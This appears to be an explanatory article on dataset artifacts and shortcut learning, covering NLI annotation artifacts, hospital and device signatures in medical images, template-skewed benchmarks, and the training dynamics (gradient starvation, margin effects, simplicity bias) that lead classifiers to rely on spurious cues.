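# Dataset artifacts, shortcut learning and brittle classifiers

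## What a benchmark score measures, and how a shortcut can raise it

A dataset artifact is a pattern in labelled examples that predicts the label because of how people made the dataset, not because of the task. Suppose that in a set of bird photographs, only those of waterbirds carry a photographer's signature. A program trained on that set can tell waterbirds from landbirds by finding the signature. It will score well on other photographs from the same set and badly on photographs without signatures. Researchers call the signature rule a shortcut, and the process that produces it shortcut learning. Shortcuts make test scores hard to interpret, because a program that recognizes waterbirds and one that detects signatures can earn the same score.

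### Classifiers, training and the held-out test

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, and returns one label from a fixed list. Developers rarely write the function by hand. They collect examples with correct labels, choose a model whose output depends on many adjustable numbers (its parameters), and define a loss, which measures how far the model's prediction is from the correct label. Training adjusts the parameters to minimize the average loss over the training examples. The loss doesn't specify how the model should solve the task. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) points out that a model trained on landbirds and waterbirds receives images and labels, but no explanation of what makes a bird one or the other.

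Developers estimate how the classifier will do on new inputs by shuffling their examples, training on one part and testing on the rest. A benchmark makes this private check public. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, give it four components: a prediction problem, a dataset with a fixed split into training and test items, a metric, and a leaderboard that ranks models by score. They trace the practice to the late 1980s, when DARPA, the American defence research agency, needed a way to tell whether the artificial intelligence projects it funded were making progress.

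What the score estimates has an exact definition. For a classifier $f$, a test set of $n$ items $(x_i, y_i)$ and an error measure $\ell$, the test error is

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i).$$

If the loss $\ell$ is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, the test error is the share of wrong answers, and accuracy is one minus that share. The quantity of interest is the expected error, $R(f) = \mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X), Y)]$, which is the average loss over the whole population that the test items came from. Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that the test error can be read as an estimate of the expected error if the test items are independent of the model, which rules out training on them, if they are independent samples from one distribution, and if there are enough of them.

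The population in that definition is the benchmark distribution, which is everything that the same collection process could have produced. The deployment distribution is the population on which someone will later use the classifier, and none of the three conditions involves it. A claim that a model "can recognise objects" or "understands sentences" therefore needs further assumptions, which the score cannot justify.

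Random splitting draws training and test items from the same distribution, so every correlation that held in training reappears in the test, as Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025) observe in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*. They count this as the foundation of the method, which is right for estimating expected error, but it makes artifacts harder to catch. If a signature marks 95% of the waterbirds in the training photographs, it marks about 95% of them in the test photographs as well.

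### Artifact, shortcut, brittleness

Most later work on shortcuts starts from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020). Its smallest example is a network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout. When the researchers removed the link between position and shape, its accuracy fell to the level of random guessing, because it had learned the objects' positions and nothing useful about their shape.

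Geirhos and colleagues sort all possible decision rules by the data they work on. The rule "answer star if the picture contains a white pixel" fails even on the training pictures, since both shapes contain white pixels. Overfitting rules work on the training pictures but fail on new ones from the same distribution. Shortcut rules work on both but fail on pictures that differ systematically, called out-of-distribution data. The intended solution, classification by shape, works on all of them. In the toy example, at least three rules (shape, position, and a count of white pixels, because the moons were smaller) answer every ordinary test picture correctly, so the ordinary test can't distinguish between them.

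An artifact is a property of the data, while a shortcut is a decision rule the model learns that relies on an artifact or another unintended cue. The intended feature is the property the task's designers wanted the classifier to use. Brittleness describes the model's behaviour, and means a sharp loss of accuracy after a change to the input that should not matter. A dataset can contain an artifact without the model learning a shortcut, and a model can use a shortcut without being brittle. For example, Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which is built to respond to a pattern in much the same way wherever it appears, could not have learned the position shortcut, even though its training data would have contained the same artifact.

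Not every shortcut rests on an artifact. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* distinguishes correlations introduced by faulty sampling, such as the signatures, from correlations that exist in the world. Cows usually stand on grass, so a classifier that detects grass will label most cow photographs correctly, but Geirhos and colleagues report that such models fail when the cow is on a beach. Whether a rule is a shortcut depends on the task. Someone sorting photographs by habitat would want the classifier to use the grass and ignore the animal. How much damage a shortcut does depends on the deployment distribution, and a grass detector used to find cows might work for years on one farm.

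The same paper describes a more serious case from medical imaging. A classifier detected pneumonia well in chest X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from hospitals that weren't in its training data. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance by a metal token visible in the scan. Because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, the token helped it classify many scans correctly.

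Shortcut learning is often named after Clever Hans, a horse exhibited in Germany in the early 1900s that tapped out answers to arithmetic problems with his hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that the horse was reading small involuntary movements of the questioner, who tensed as the taps approached the right number and relaxed when they reached it. Hans gave 50 correct answers out of 56 when he could see the questioner and 2 out of 35 when he could not.

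Drawing on comparative psychology, Geirhos and colleagues argue that researchers should not credit a model with a high-level ability when shortcut learning would adequately explain the result. This places the burden of proof on the claim that the model has the ability. As they note, it does not imply that the ability is absent.

### A worked example

Suppose a test has 1,000 items with two possible labels, and a cue unrelated to the task matches the correct label in 900 of them. A classifier that uses only the cue scores 90%, so it ranks higher on the leaderboard than a classifier that uses the intended feature and scores 85%.

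On a population where the cue agrees with the label half the time, the cue reader scores 50% and the other classifier still scores 85%. If the cue agrees in only 10% of items, the scores are 10% and 85%. The cue reader's accuracy equals the rate at which the cue and label agree, so it falls behind the other classifier once that rate drops below 85%. This assumes that the other classifier's mistakes are unrelated to the cue, which keeps its accuracy at 85%.

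A larger test set would not have helped, because it would only have given a more precise estimate of how the cue reader performs in a population where the cue is right nine times in ten. The sampling error on a score of 90% is roughly two percentage points either way with 1,000 items and about 0.2 with 100,000.

The test set already contained evidence against the cue reader. On the 100 items where the cue and label disagree, it gets every answer wrong, while the classifier that uses the intended feature gets about 85 right. The average score hides this difference because the other 900 items outnumber these nine to one. If the cue had agreed with the label on all 1,000 items, as position did with shape in the star and moon pictures, there would have been no items where they disagree, and someone would have had to make them.

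### Natural language inference

Much of the evidence on artifacts in text comes from natural language inference (NLI). Given two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, the task is to decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or is neutral towards it, meaning that the hypothesis may or may not be true. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) reprints an example with the premise "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock." The hypothesis "There are at least three people on a loading dock" follows from the premise, so its label is entailment. "A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family" might be true, so it is neutral. "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks" is a contradiction.

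The intended feature here is a relation between two sentences, and in principle the hypothesis alone should give little information about the label. Yet a classifier that answered "contradiction" whenever the hypothesis contained "not" would get the last pair right without the premise. If "not" appears more often in the dataset's contradictions than in its other hypotheses, the word is an artifact. Gururangan and colleagues called such patterns annotation artifacts and traced them to the habits of the people who wrote the hypotheses. They stress that these patterns do not make any single example incorrect. The bamboo pair, for instance, is a valid contradiction. The fault is in the distribution of the examples, so proofreading them one at a time will not find it.

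The example comes from the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) introduced in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*. It holds 570,152 sentence pairs. Nearly all the premises are photo captions. For each premise, paid online workers wrote one hypothesis for each of the three labels, so blind guessing scores about a third. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduced MultiNLI, which has 433,000 pairs collected in much the same way. Its premises come from ten genres, including fiction, travel guides and telephone conversations.

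MultiNLI covers ten genres, but its training data comes from only five. The test has a "matched" part from those five and a "mismatched" part from the others. ESIM, a leading NLI model at the time, scored 72.3% on the matched part and 72.1% on the mismatched part, which is good evidence that it did not depend on the genre of the premise. The scores are much weaker evidence that it did not rely on artifacts in the hypotheses. A change of distribution exposes a shortcut only if it changes the cue that the shortcut uses, and workers wrote hypotheses to the same three-label recipe in all ten genres, so their habits can appear in both parts of the test.

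### Overfitting, leakage and memorised answers

Several other faults can make a score misleading, and each needs a different check. The table shows where a model's accuracy holds up and where it drops when only one fault is present, but real models have a mix of them.

| What produces the answers | Training items | Published test items | Fresh items from the benchmark distribution | Items where the cue is absent or reversed |
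|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overfitting | high | lower | lower | lower |
| Leaked or memorised test items | high | high | lower | lower |
| A shortcut | high | high | high | lower |
| The intended feature | high | high | high | high |

Overfitting shows up as a gap between training and test scores. For example, when Bowman and colleagues introduced SNLI, they reported that a classifier built on individual words and word pairs scored 99.7% on the training items and 78.2% on the test items. Held-out tests are designed to reveal this gap and do so well, but a shortcut doesn't create one, because the cue is as common in the test items as in the training items.

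A whole field can also overfit by tuning thousands of models against one public test set. Sculley and colleagues, at the competition platform Kaggle, were surprised by studies that found little sign of this. Models built for ImageNet, the standard image benchmark, kept nearly the same ranking on newly collected data. This suggests that reusing the test set did little harm, but it doesn't rule out shortcuts, because new images gathered to resemble the old ones will tend to contain the same regularities.

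Leakage, in the narrow sense, means that test items or near copies of them have reached the training data. It breaks the condition that test items be independent of the model, whereas a shortcut can exist without breaking any of the three conditions. Both NLI datasets guard against one route for leakage. In SNLI, each original caption occurs in only one of the training, development and test sets, and in MultiNLI no premise appears in more than one. These precautions could not remove the artifacts in the hypotheses, because a word that is common in contradictions across the whole dataset stays common in them however the premises are divided.

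Sculley and colleagues use "leakage" more broadly, for anything in the evaluation data that lets a model use information it should not have, and some of their cases are artifacts in the sense defined above. In a Kaggle competition to find simulated alien signals in radio telescope data, the organisers processed the files in order of class and left the timestamps unchanged, so a file's timestamp revealed its class. They also matched the averages of the artificial signals to the real background, but computed the artificial signals' averages at a lower numerical precision, which left a tiny difference that was enough to separate the classes. Removing duplicates between the training and test files would have fixed neither problem.

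Memorised answers have become a larger worry with language models, whose training text may include published benchmarks and their solutions. Such a model can return a stored answer without applying any rule. *Benchmark Inflation* (2024) describes how to check for this by building a new test set, showing statistically that it could have come from the same distribution as the public one, and comparing accuracy on the two. If accuracy drops on the new set by more than chance allows, the model has probably seen the public items before. A model that relies on a shortcut would still pass this check, because the more closely the new set matches the old distribution, the more faithfully it reproduces the cue.

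## How artifacts get into datasets

Artifacts usually come from ordinary decisions about how to collect data. Someone who knows how a dataset was collected can often guess what cues it contains before training a model on it. Almost every collection procedure leaves marks that a model can detect, such as a writer's favourite words or a scanner's noise, so anyone inspecting a dataset should look for marks that appear more often with one label than another.

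### People write the examples

SNLI's workers had to write three hypotheses for each photo caption, one for each label. Gururangan and colleagues suggest that the workers used rules of thumb to finish quickly. The researchers tried to reconstruct those rules from the words and hypothesis lengths associated with each label.

An easy way to contradict a caption is to deny it, so "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" are strong signs of contradiction. Another is to describe something incompatible with nearly any caption. A sleeping person is not doing whatever the caption describes, and a naked person is not wearing the clothes it mentions. "Cat" was also common in contradictions, probably because many of the photographs showed dogs.

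The safe way to write an entailed hypothesis is to make it vaguer than the caption. Workers seem to have changed dogs to animals, guitars to instruments and beaches to "outdoors", and replaced exact numbers with "some" or "at least". A neutral hypothesis needs a detail that the caption leaves open, so they added adjectives such as "tall" and "sad", or gave a purpose, for example that a woman sells bamboo sticks to help provide for her family.

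These methods also affect length, since leaving things out shortens a sentence and adding a purpose lengthens it. The median neutral hypothesis in SNLI has 9 tokens (roughly, words and punctuation marks), while 60% of entailments have 7 or fewer. Half of the hypotheses with at least 12 tokens are neutral, and about half of those with 5 or fewer are entailments. Both shares would be near a third if length were unrelated to the label. In 8.8% of entailments, but only 0.2% of other hypotheses, every word appears in the premise, which suggests that workers wrote these entailments by deleting part of the caption.

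Many words in SNLI's hypotheses are individually uncommon but strongly predict the label. The five words most closely tied to contradiction each occur in between 0.1% and 3.2% of SNLI's contradictions, and the highest such share in MultiNLI is 7.6%. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, Proebsting and Poliak (2024) counted such words in a subset of about 134,000 SNLI pairs. They found that 93% of hypotheses containing "Nobody" were contradictions, 85% of those containing "tall" were neutral, and 92% of those containing "least" were entailments. Because many small cues add up, searching the data for a single word would miss most of the problem. A classifier that never saw the premises could label about two thirds of SNLI's test items correctly.

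Some of the habits may have come from the instructions. The guidelines gave workers one example, with the premise "Two dogs are running through a field." The entailed hypothesis was "There are animals outdoors", which replaces the dogs with a general word, drops the number and reduces the field to "outdoors". The neutral hypothesis added a purpose clause, with puppies running "to catch a stick". Gururangan and colleagues think that this example probably primed the workers, but they did not repeat the task with a different example, so the evidence is circumstantial. Priming also can't explain why workers used negation heavily, since the example contradiction put the pets on a couch and contained no negation. Still, when inspecting a dataset that people wrote to order, it helps to read the instructions first and then try writing a few dozen items, because the tricks that come to mind will probably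 have occurred to the workers too.

### A language model writes the examples

Developers now often have a language model write the examples, because it is cheaper and faster than hiring people. Proebsting and Poliak tested whether this removes the artifacts. They gave three models from 2023 the same instructions the SNLI workers had received, along with about a third of SNLI's training premises. They then trained two classifiers on the hypotheses alone. One was naive Bayes, which treats each word as a separate piece of evidence for a label, and the other was built on BERT, an older neural language model. Random guessing would be correct about a third of the time.

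| Author of the hypotheses | Naive Bayes | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI workers | 64% | 72% |
| Mistral 7B | 80% | 86% |
| Llama 2 70B | 85% | 91% |
| GPT-4 | 92% | 96% |

All three models left stronger artifacts than the human workers had, and bad labelling was not the cause. Proebsting and Poliak checked 300 pairs from each dataset by hand and agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels and 92.7% of SNLI's. (They dropped a fourth model, PaLM 2, after agreeing with only 77% of its labels.) GPT-4's dataset had the most accurate labels but was also the easiest to solve without reading the premise, so a developer who checked only the labels would have judged it better than SNLI and the other two models' datasets.

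The generated contradictions were repetitive. Given a premise about two women hiking in the wilderness, GPT-4 wrote "Two women are swimming in a pool." This is a valid contradiction, but "swimming in a pool" appears in more than 10,000 of GPT-4's contradictions, over a fifth of them. In Mistral's set, "sitting on a bench" appears about as often. This is probably because SNLI's workers each had their own writing habits, while a single model with a single prompt tends to produce the same few phrases.

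Some of the models' habits resemble those of the human workers. Classifiers trained on the SNLI workers' hypotheses scored higher on GPT-4's hypotheses (82% with naive Bayes, 88% with BERT) than on new ones from SNLI itself. Like the workers, GPT-4 used "outdoors" for entailment, but more consistently. Several other give-away words ("There" for GPT-4, "catch" for Llama and "couch" for Mistral) match the prompt's example about the dogs. This makes it somewhat more plausible that the example primed the human workers too, although Proebsting and Poliak didn't vary it either.

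Their figures come from the unfiltered output of older models. Newer models may write more varied text, which someone assessing a generated dataset can check by counting repeated phrases under each label and comparing them with the prompt.

### The classes come from different sources

Artifacts can arise even when nobody writes the examples, as with the pneumonia classifier mentioned earlier, which learned to recognise hospitals. That classifier comes from *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018), which used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a hospital network in Indiana. The pneumonia rate was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

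Zech and colleagues measured performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUC). This is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen scan with pneumonia above a randomly chosen scan without it, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Consider a rule that ignores the image and ranks every Mount Sinai scan above every NIH scan. If a share $s$ of the pneumonia scans comes from Mount Sinai, and a share $t$ of the other scans comes from NIH, then

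$$\text{AUC} = st + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[s(1-t) + (1-s)t\big] = \frac{s+t}{2}.$$

In the full data from these two sites, $s$ is about 0.915 and $t$ about 0.799, which gives 0.857. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for this rule on their test scans.

A neural network trained on both sites scored 0.931 on a mixed test set. It scored lower within each site, 0.805 on Mount Sinai scans and 0.733 on NIH scans, because identifying the hospital can't help rank scans that all come from the same one. On Indiana scans, which it had not seen in training, it scored 0.815. The Indiana data contained only 39 pneumonia cases, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.745 to 0.885. Still, the network did about as well in Indiana as within each of its own hospitals, and lost only the extra score it had gained on the mixed set by telling the hospitals apart.

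To isolate the cause, Zech and colleagues built five training sets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two sites. Each set had 10,000 patients from each site and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on mixed test scans from both sites | AUC on Indiana scans |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
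| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

Skewing the rates raised the score on the internal test but lowered it on the external test in Indiana, where the balanced set scored highest.

Some of the original gap in pneumonia rates came from the patients, since most Mount Sinai scans were taken with portable machines, which staff used for inpatients too unstable to go to the radiology department. Some of it probably came from the labels. The program that labelled Mount Sinai's scans counted pneumonia whenever a radiologist had raised it as a possibility, which was a looser standard than at the other two sites. Restricting the data to one hospital would not have solved the problem. Mount Sinai's wards and emergency department used scanners from different manufacturers and had different pneumonia rates (41.1% and 32.8%), and a network distinguished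 the two departments' scans without error. The researchers noticed the visible differences, which included inverted colours, only when they inspected the images by hand.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups assembled training data whose positive and negative examples came from entirely separate sources. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt a typical example. Its 408 positive X-rays came from a public collection of figures from scientific papers and other online images, and its negatives all came from NIH. Any consistent difference between the two collections, including the arrows drawn on some of the figures, predicted the diagnosis. Networks trained on this dataset did well on held-out images from it but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain.

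To check which cues mattered, DeGrave and colleagues took the small markers that show the left or right side of the body and swapped them between positive and negative images. A marker in the style of the positive collection raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, while swapping random patches of the same size had less effect. They also trained networks on a better-matched dataset, with positives and negatives from the same region of Spain, but performance again dropped sharply on outside data. The negatives in this dataset came from a single hospital and the positives from several, in different years.

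*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports that the positive and negative X-rays in COVIDx, an open COVID-19 dataset that computer scientists assembled, differ in sharpness and contrast. The paper's tests found neither difference in three datasets that medical professionals had curated, though the tests could detect only the kinds of cue they were built for. Text datasets can have the same fault, for instance if a fake-news corpus takes its true articles from one news agency and its false ones from other websites.

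Even identical equipment can introduce artifacts. In *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026) examined four machines of the same model for photoacoustic imaging, which fires laser pulses into tissue and records the resulting ultrasound. Each machine had its own pattern of noise, laser energy or faulty sensors. Using scans of 295 people from two of the machines, they trained networks to detect peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that supply the limbs, and varied how strongly the machine used was correlated with the diagnosis.

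Bender and colleagues measured the match between machine and diagnosis with the phi coefficient, which is 0 when the two are unrelated and 1 or −1 when one fully determines the other. Bias was already evident at a phi of 0.25. If each machine scans the same number of people and half of all the people are ill, this means illness rates of 62.5% on one machine and 37.5% on the other, a gap that could easily arise in a small study. At full correlation, the network classified everyone on one machine as ill and everyone on the other as healthy. The two machines were different versions of the same scanner model, which may explain some of the differences between them. The researchers also created the correlations by selecting which patients to include, so their experiment shows how such a correlation affects a classifier but not how often published datasets contain one.

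Some cues in medical images aren't tied to a particular source. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, and Zech and colleagues point out that the tube often appears in NIH scans labelled with that condition. A classifier could learn to find the tube and then miss untreated patients in an emergency department, who still need the diagnosis. Testing at a second hospital might not reveal the problem, because hospitals everywhere use chest tubes. It is more useful to check when staff took each image and whether treatment had already begun.

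### Templates produce lopsided answers

Many recent benchmarks generate questions by filling templates with facts from an existing database. VSI-Bench, which tests whether models understand the layout of rooms in videos, generates most of its questions this way, using object counts, sizes and positions from 3D scans of real rooms. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* that more than half of its counting questions have the answer "2". A model that always answers "2" would get most of them right without using the videos.

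Other question types are also skewed. Room sizes cluster around a typical value, and some objects tend to occupy particular places in questions about the order in which things appear. Dishwashers hardly vary in size, so a model can answer questions about their size without the video. In CV-Bench, a similar benchmark for images, some questions ask which of two objects is closer to the camera. Books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 questions that include them, while a bookcase is the closer object in none of the 42 that include one.

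Dishwashers are about the same size in the real world too, so the answer key is correct. The regularity counts as an artifact here because the designers meant to test what a model can see. The position of books in CV-Bench more likely reflects which images and object pairs the designers happened to sample. Either kind of skew can pass into training data, because questions generated from new rooms with the same templates tend to repeat it. These skews are easy to find by grouping the questions by template, then by the objects they mention, and counting the answers in each group.

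### Whole datasets carry a signature

Image datasets differ from one another even when their creators tried to make them general. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) trained a classifier to identify which dataset a photograph came from, and it did much better than chance. Liu and He (2024) repeated the experiment in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* with modern neural networks and far larger, more varied datasets, and the networks could still identify the source.

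Hospital scans also contain signs of where they were taken. Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify the hospital, and it was right for 99.95% of NIH scans and 99.98% of Mount Sinai scans. When they divided each NIH scan into 49 regions, on average about 36 of them were each enough to identify NIH with at least 95% certainty, so cropping out the metal token would not have hidden the source.

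Cleaning images doesn't reliably remove the signature of the machine that produced them. Bender and colleagues corrected their images for faulty sensors, noise and differences in depth, which made images from the two machines look much more alike. A network could still identify the machine perfectly from the full image, and it reached an AUC of 0.98 on patches covering about 1% of the area.

A signature shared by every image in a dataset can't predict labels within that dataset. It becomes an artifact when someone combines datasets that have different proportions of each label. Balancing the labels overall doesn't prevent this, because a pooled set can be half ill and half healthy while 90% of the ill patients come from one source. A table of labels by source will show the imbalance if whoever pooled the data recorded each item's source.

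## Why training settles on shortcuts

An artifact does harm only if the model uses it. Models often do, sometimes because it predicts the training labels better than the intended features do. In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) trained a network to tell low digits from high ones on Colored MNIST, a set of tinted handwritten digits. A quarter of the labels are wrong by design, so a model that uses only shape can score at most 75%. Colour matched the label in 90% of one part of the training data and 80% of the other, so the network could reduce its loss further by using colour. It reached 91.1% accuracy in training but 23.7% on a test in which colour matched the label only 10% of the time.

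Shortcuts are harder to explain when the intended feature predicts every label. For example, a classifier could bring the training loss to zero using only the bird's body to identify waterbirds, but classifiers trained on bird photographs still depend on the background.

### A worked example

Logistic regression with two inputs already shows the effect. Let the label $y$ be +1 or −1. The intended feature is $x_1 = y$, which is always right. The cue is $x_2 = 3s$, where $s$ equals $y$ in 90% of items and $-y$ in the rest. The model computes $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ and predicts the sign. The margin of an item is $m = y(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2)$, which is positive when the prediction is right, and the loss on the item is $\log(1+e^{-m})$. Gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ changes the weights at each step by

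$$\Delta w = \eta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}\; y\,x\right].$$

The fraction determines how strongly the item influences the weight update. It is one half when the margin is zero, close to 1 when the model is badly wrong, and close to 0 when the model is confidently right.

Both weights start at zero, so every item has weight one half in the gradient. The gradient has magnitude $\tfrac12 \times 1 = 0.5$ for the intended feature and $\tfrac12 \times 3 \times (0.9 - 0.1) = 1.2$ for the cue. After one step the weights are $0.5\eta$ and $1.2\eta$. An item with a helpful cue has margin $0.5\eta + 3.6\eta = 4.1\eta$, and an item with a misleading cue has margin $0.5\eta - 3.6\eta = -3.1\eta$. The model is now right on 90% of items and wrong on every item with a misleading cue, whatever the learning rate.

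The table follows the same model at a learning rate of 0.1.

| Steps | Output from intended feature ($w_1$) | Output from cue ($3w_2$) | Margin, helpful cue | Margin, misleading cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.36 | 0.41 | −0.31 |
| 16 | 0.42 | 1.70 | 2.11 | −1.28 |
| 100 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.9 | 0.0 |
| 1,000 | 4.0 | 1.1 | 5.1 | 2.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 11.0 | 1.1 | 12.1 | 9.9 |

For the first 16 training steps, the model gets worse on the misleading items because the helpful ones outnumber them nine to one. By then, each misleading item influences the model's updates about seven times as strongly as a helpful one, and the model starts to improve on the misleading items. It needs about 100 steps to classify them correctly.

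Even then, the model still uses the cue. The cue's contribution settles at $\tfrac12\ln 9 \approx 1.1$, where the two groups' pulls on $w_2$ cancel. Its share of the output falls only because $w_1$ keeps growing. Each pull shrinks exponentially as the margin rises, so $w_1$ grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, and halving the cue's share takes roughly the square of the training time. After 1,000 steps the model gets every training item right, but a misleading cue four times as strong as those in training would still reverse its answer.

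For a cue of size $B$ that agrees with the label with probability $p$, the first training step misclassifies the items where the cue disagrees with the label whenever $B^2(2p-1) > 1$. With $B = 3$, a cue that is right 56% of the time causes these errors. With $B = 1$, no imperfect cue does. Someone fitting this regression could avoid the initial errors by rescaling the cue's column, but in a photograph or a sentence the cue doesn't come as a separate column.

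### Slow correction and starved features

In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) proved for general $B$ and $p$ that the cue's share of the output in this task shrinks in proportion to $1/\ln t$, where $t$ is training time. The share shrinks more slowly when the cue predicts the label better. They call this effect statistical skew because it depends on how many items carry a helpful cue.

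To isolate the effect of group size in neural networks, researchers took two copies of a set of images and added a cue that agreed with the label in one copy and disagreed in the other. They then duplicated the images in the first copy until they outnumbered those in the second ten to one. The duplicates added no new information, so they changed how much each group influenced training but not which boundaries could separate the classes. Networks trained on the imbalanced set relied more on the cue than networks trained on the balanced one, both on handwritten digits and on small colour photographs.

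The helpful items in the worked example could teach the model about the intended feature, but once the cue has given them large margins, they contribute almost nothing to the gradient. Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, named this second effect gradient starvation, for the case of frequent features that slow the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki and colleagues later defined one feature as starving another if making the first stronger reduces the trained network's response to the second. They proved that this happens under cross-entropy, the standard classification loss (the logistic loss is its two-class form), when two features of unequal strength occur in overlapping sets of examples. The proof assumes a very wide network, whose output is nearly linear in its parameters.

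Their simplest demonstration uses two interlocking crescents of points and a network with 500 hidden units. When the crescents overlap horizontally, the network learns a curved boundary that follows their shape. When they are shifted slightly to leave a narrow vertical gap between them, the network learns a nearly straight boundary through the gap and ignores the vertical direction. Longer training, a different optimizer and several standard regularizers made no difference.

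Starvation can also help when the dominant feature still predicts the label at deployment, because a network that ignores weaker features has fewer ways to overfit. It does harm when the dominant feature is a shortcut, as in a test on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. A network trained to tell blond from dark hair reached 94.6% accuracy overall but 40.4% on blond men, who made up 0.85% of the training images.

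### The preference for large margins

Starvation and statistical skew apply to training that stops after a finite number of steps. When a linear model can separate the classes, gradient descent on the logistic loss converges in direction to the max-margin classifier, which has the smallest weights that give every item a margin of at least 1. In the worked example those weights are (1, 0), so the cue's influence would vanish if training continued indefinitely. With more realistic data, the max-margin classifier also uses the cue.

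One reason is what Nagarajan and colleagues call geometric skew. They observed that a linear classifier needs larger weights to separate a larger set of digit images, perhaps because a larger set contains more hard cases. The classifier can therefore use the cue for most items and put only small weights on the image features, which are enough to separate the few items with a misleading cue. This combination needs smaller weights overall than using the image features for everything. They proved that a cue of size 1 gets a weight of at least $1 - 2\sqrt{r}$, where $r$ is the size of the weights needed for the misleading items alone, divided by the size needed for all items. If $r$ is 1/16, the cue's weight is at least 0.5. If the cue is unrelated to the label, $r$ approaches 1 and a matching upper bound forces the cue's weight towards zero.

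Another reason is memorisation. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, used almost the same task as the worked example, with a cue of size 10 and 298 columns of random noise. They trained a linear model on 1,000 items, and it classified all of them correctly, with a final loss around $10^{-9}$. It scored below 40% on a test set where the cue was right 10% of the time, and about 30% on the test items with a misleading cue.

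The model used the cue to classify most training items and noise to classify the items where the cue was misleading. A large cue needs only a small weight, and each misleading item can then be corrected using its own noise values. This correction raises the item's margin in proportion to the number of noise columns, $d$, but disturbs the other items only in proportion to $\sqrt{d}$. Puli and colleagues proved that the max-margin classifier relies more on the cue than on the perfect feature when the cue is large enough, there are enough noise columns and few enough items are misleading. The model had fewer parameters than training items, so this failure doesn't require an excess of parameters.

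One study concludes that classifiers learn shortcuts because training favours large margins. In the task it examined, a classifier that has to give every training example the same margin must use the intended feature alone, provided there are more examples than input dimensions. The researchers therefore designed losses that push margins towards a common value, one of several training methods that counter shortcuts.

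### Simple features and available features

The cue in these examples has an advantage because of its size or frequency, and perhaps also because the rule that uses it is simpler. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces in the boundary needed to classify with it. In their synthetic data, a single threshold separates the classes on one coordinate. On the other coordinates, the classes alternate in five or seven bands, so the boundary needs four or six pieces.

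Every coordinate predicted the label perfectly, but the trained networks used only the simplest. Scrambling all the others left the predictions unchanged, even with 249 complex, banded coordinates and one simple one. The networks could learn the banded coordinates, and reached 100% accuracy when the researchers removed the simple one.

Shah and colleagues then changed the simple coordinate so that it allowed at most 95% accuracy, while each seven-band coordinate still allowed 100%. The networks again ignored the better features and scored about 95% on the test. This is strong evidence that the training procedure contributes to the problem, because the shortcut lowered accuracy even on the benchmark distribution. The data were artificial, though, and Shah and colleagues conjecture that the result extends to natural data. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and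 colleagues, 2023) gave a more general definition of a feature and established the bias for networks with one hidden layer.

These results seem to conflict with the margin argument, since a network that combined all the coordinates would have had a much larger margin. The conflict arises mostly because "margin" has two meanings. Shah and colleagues measure how far an input must move to cross the boundary, while the theory of gradient descent concerns margins in the space of a network's internal features. As Pezeshki and colleagues point out, a network can have a large margin in feature space and a small one in input space.

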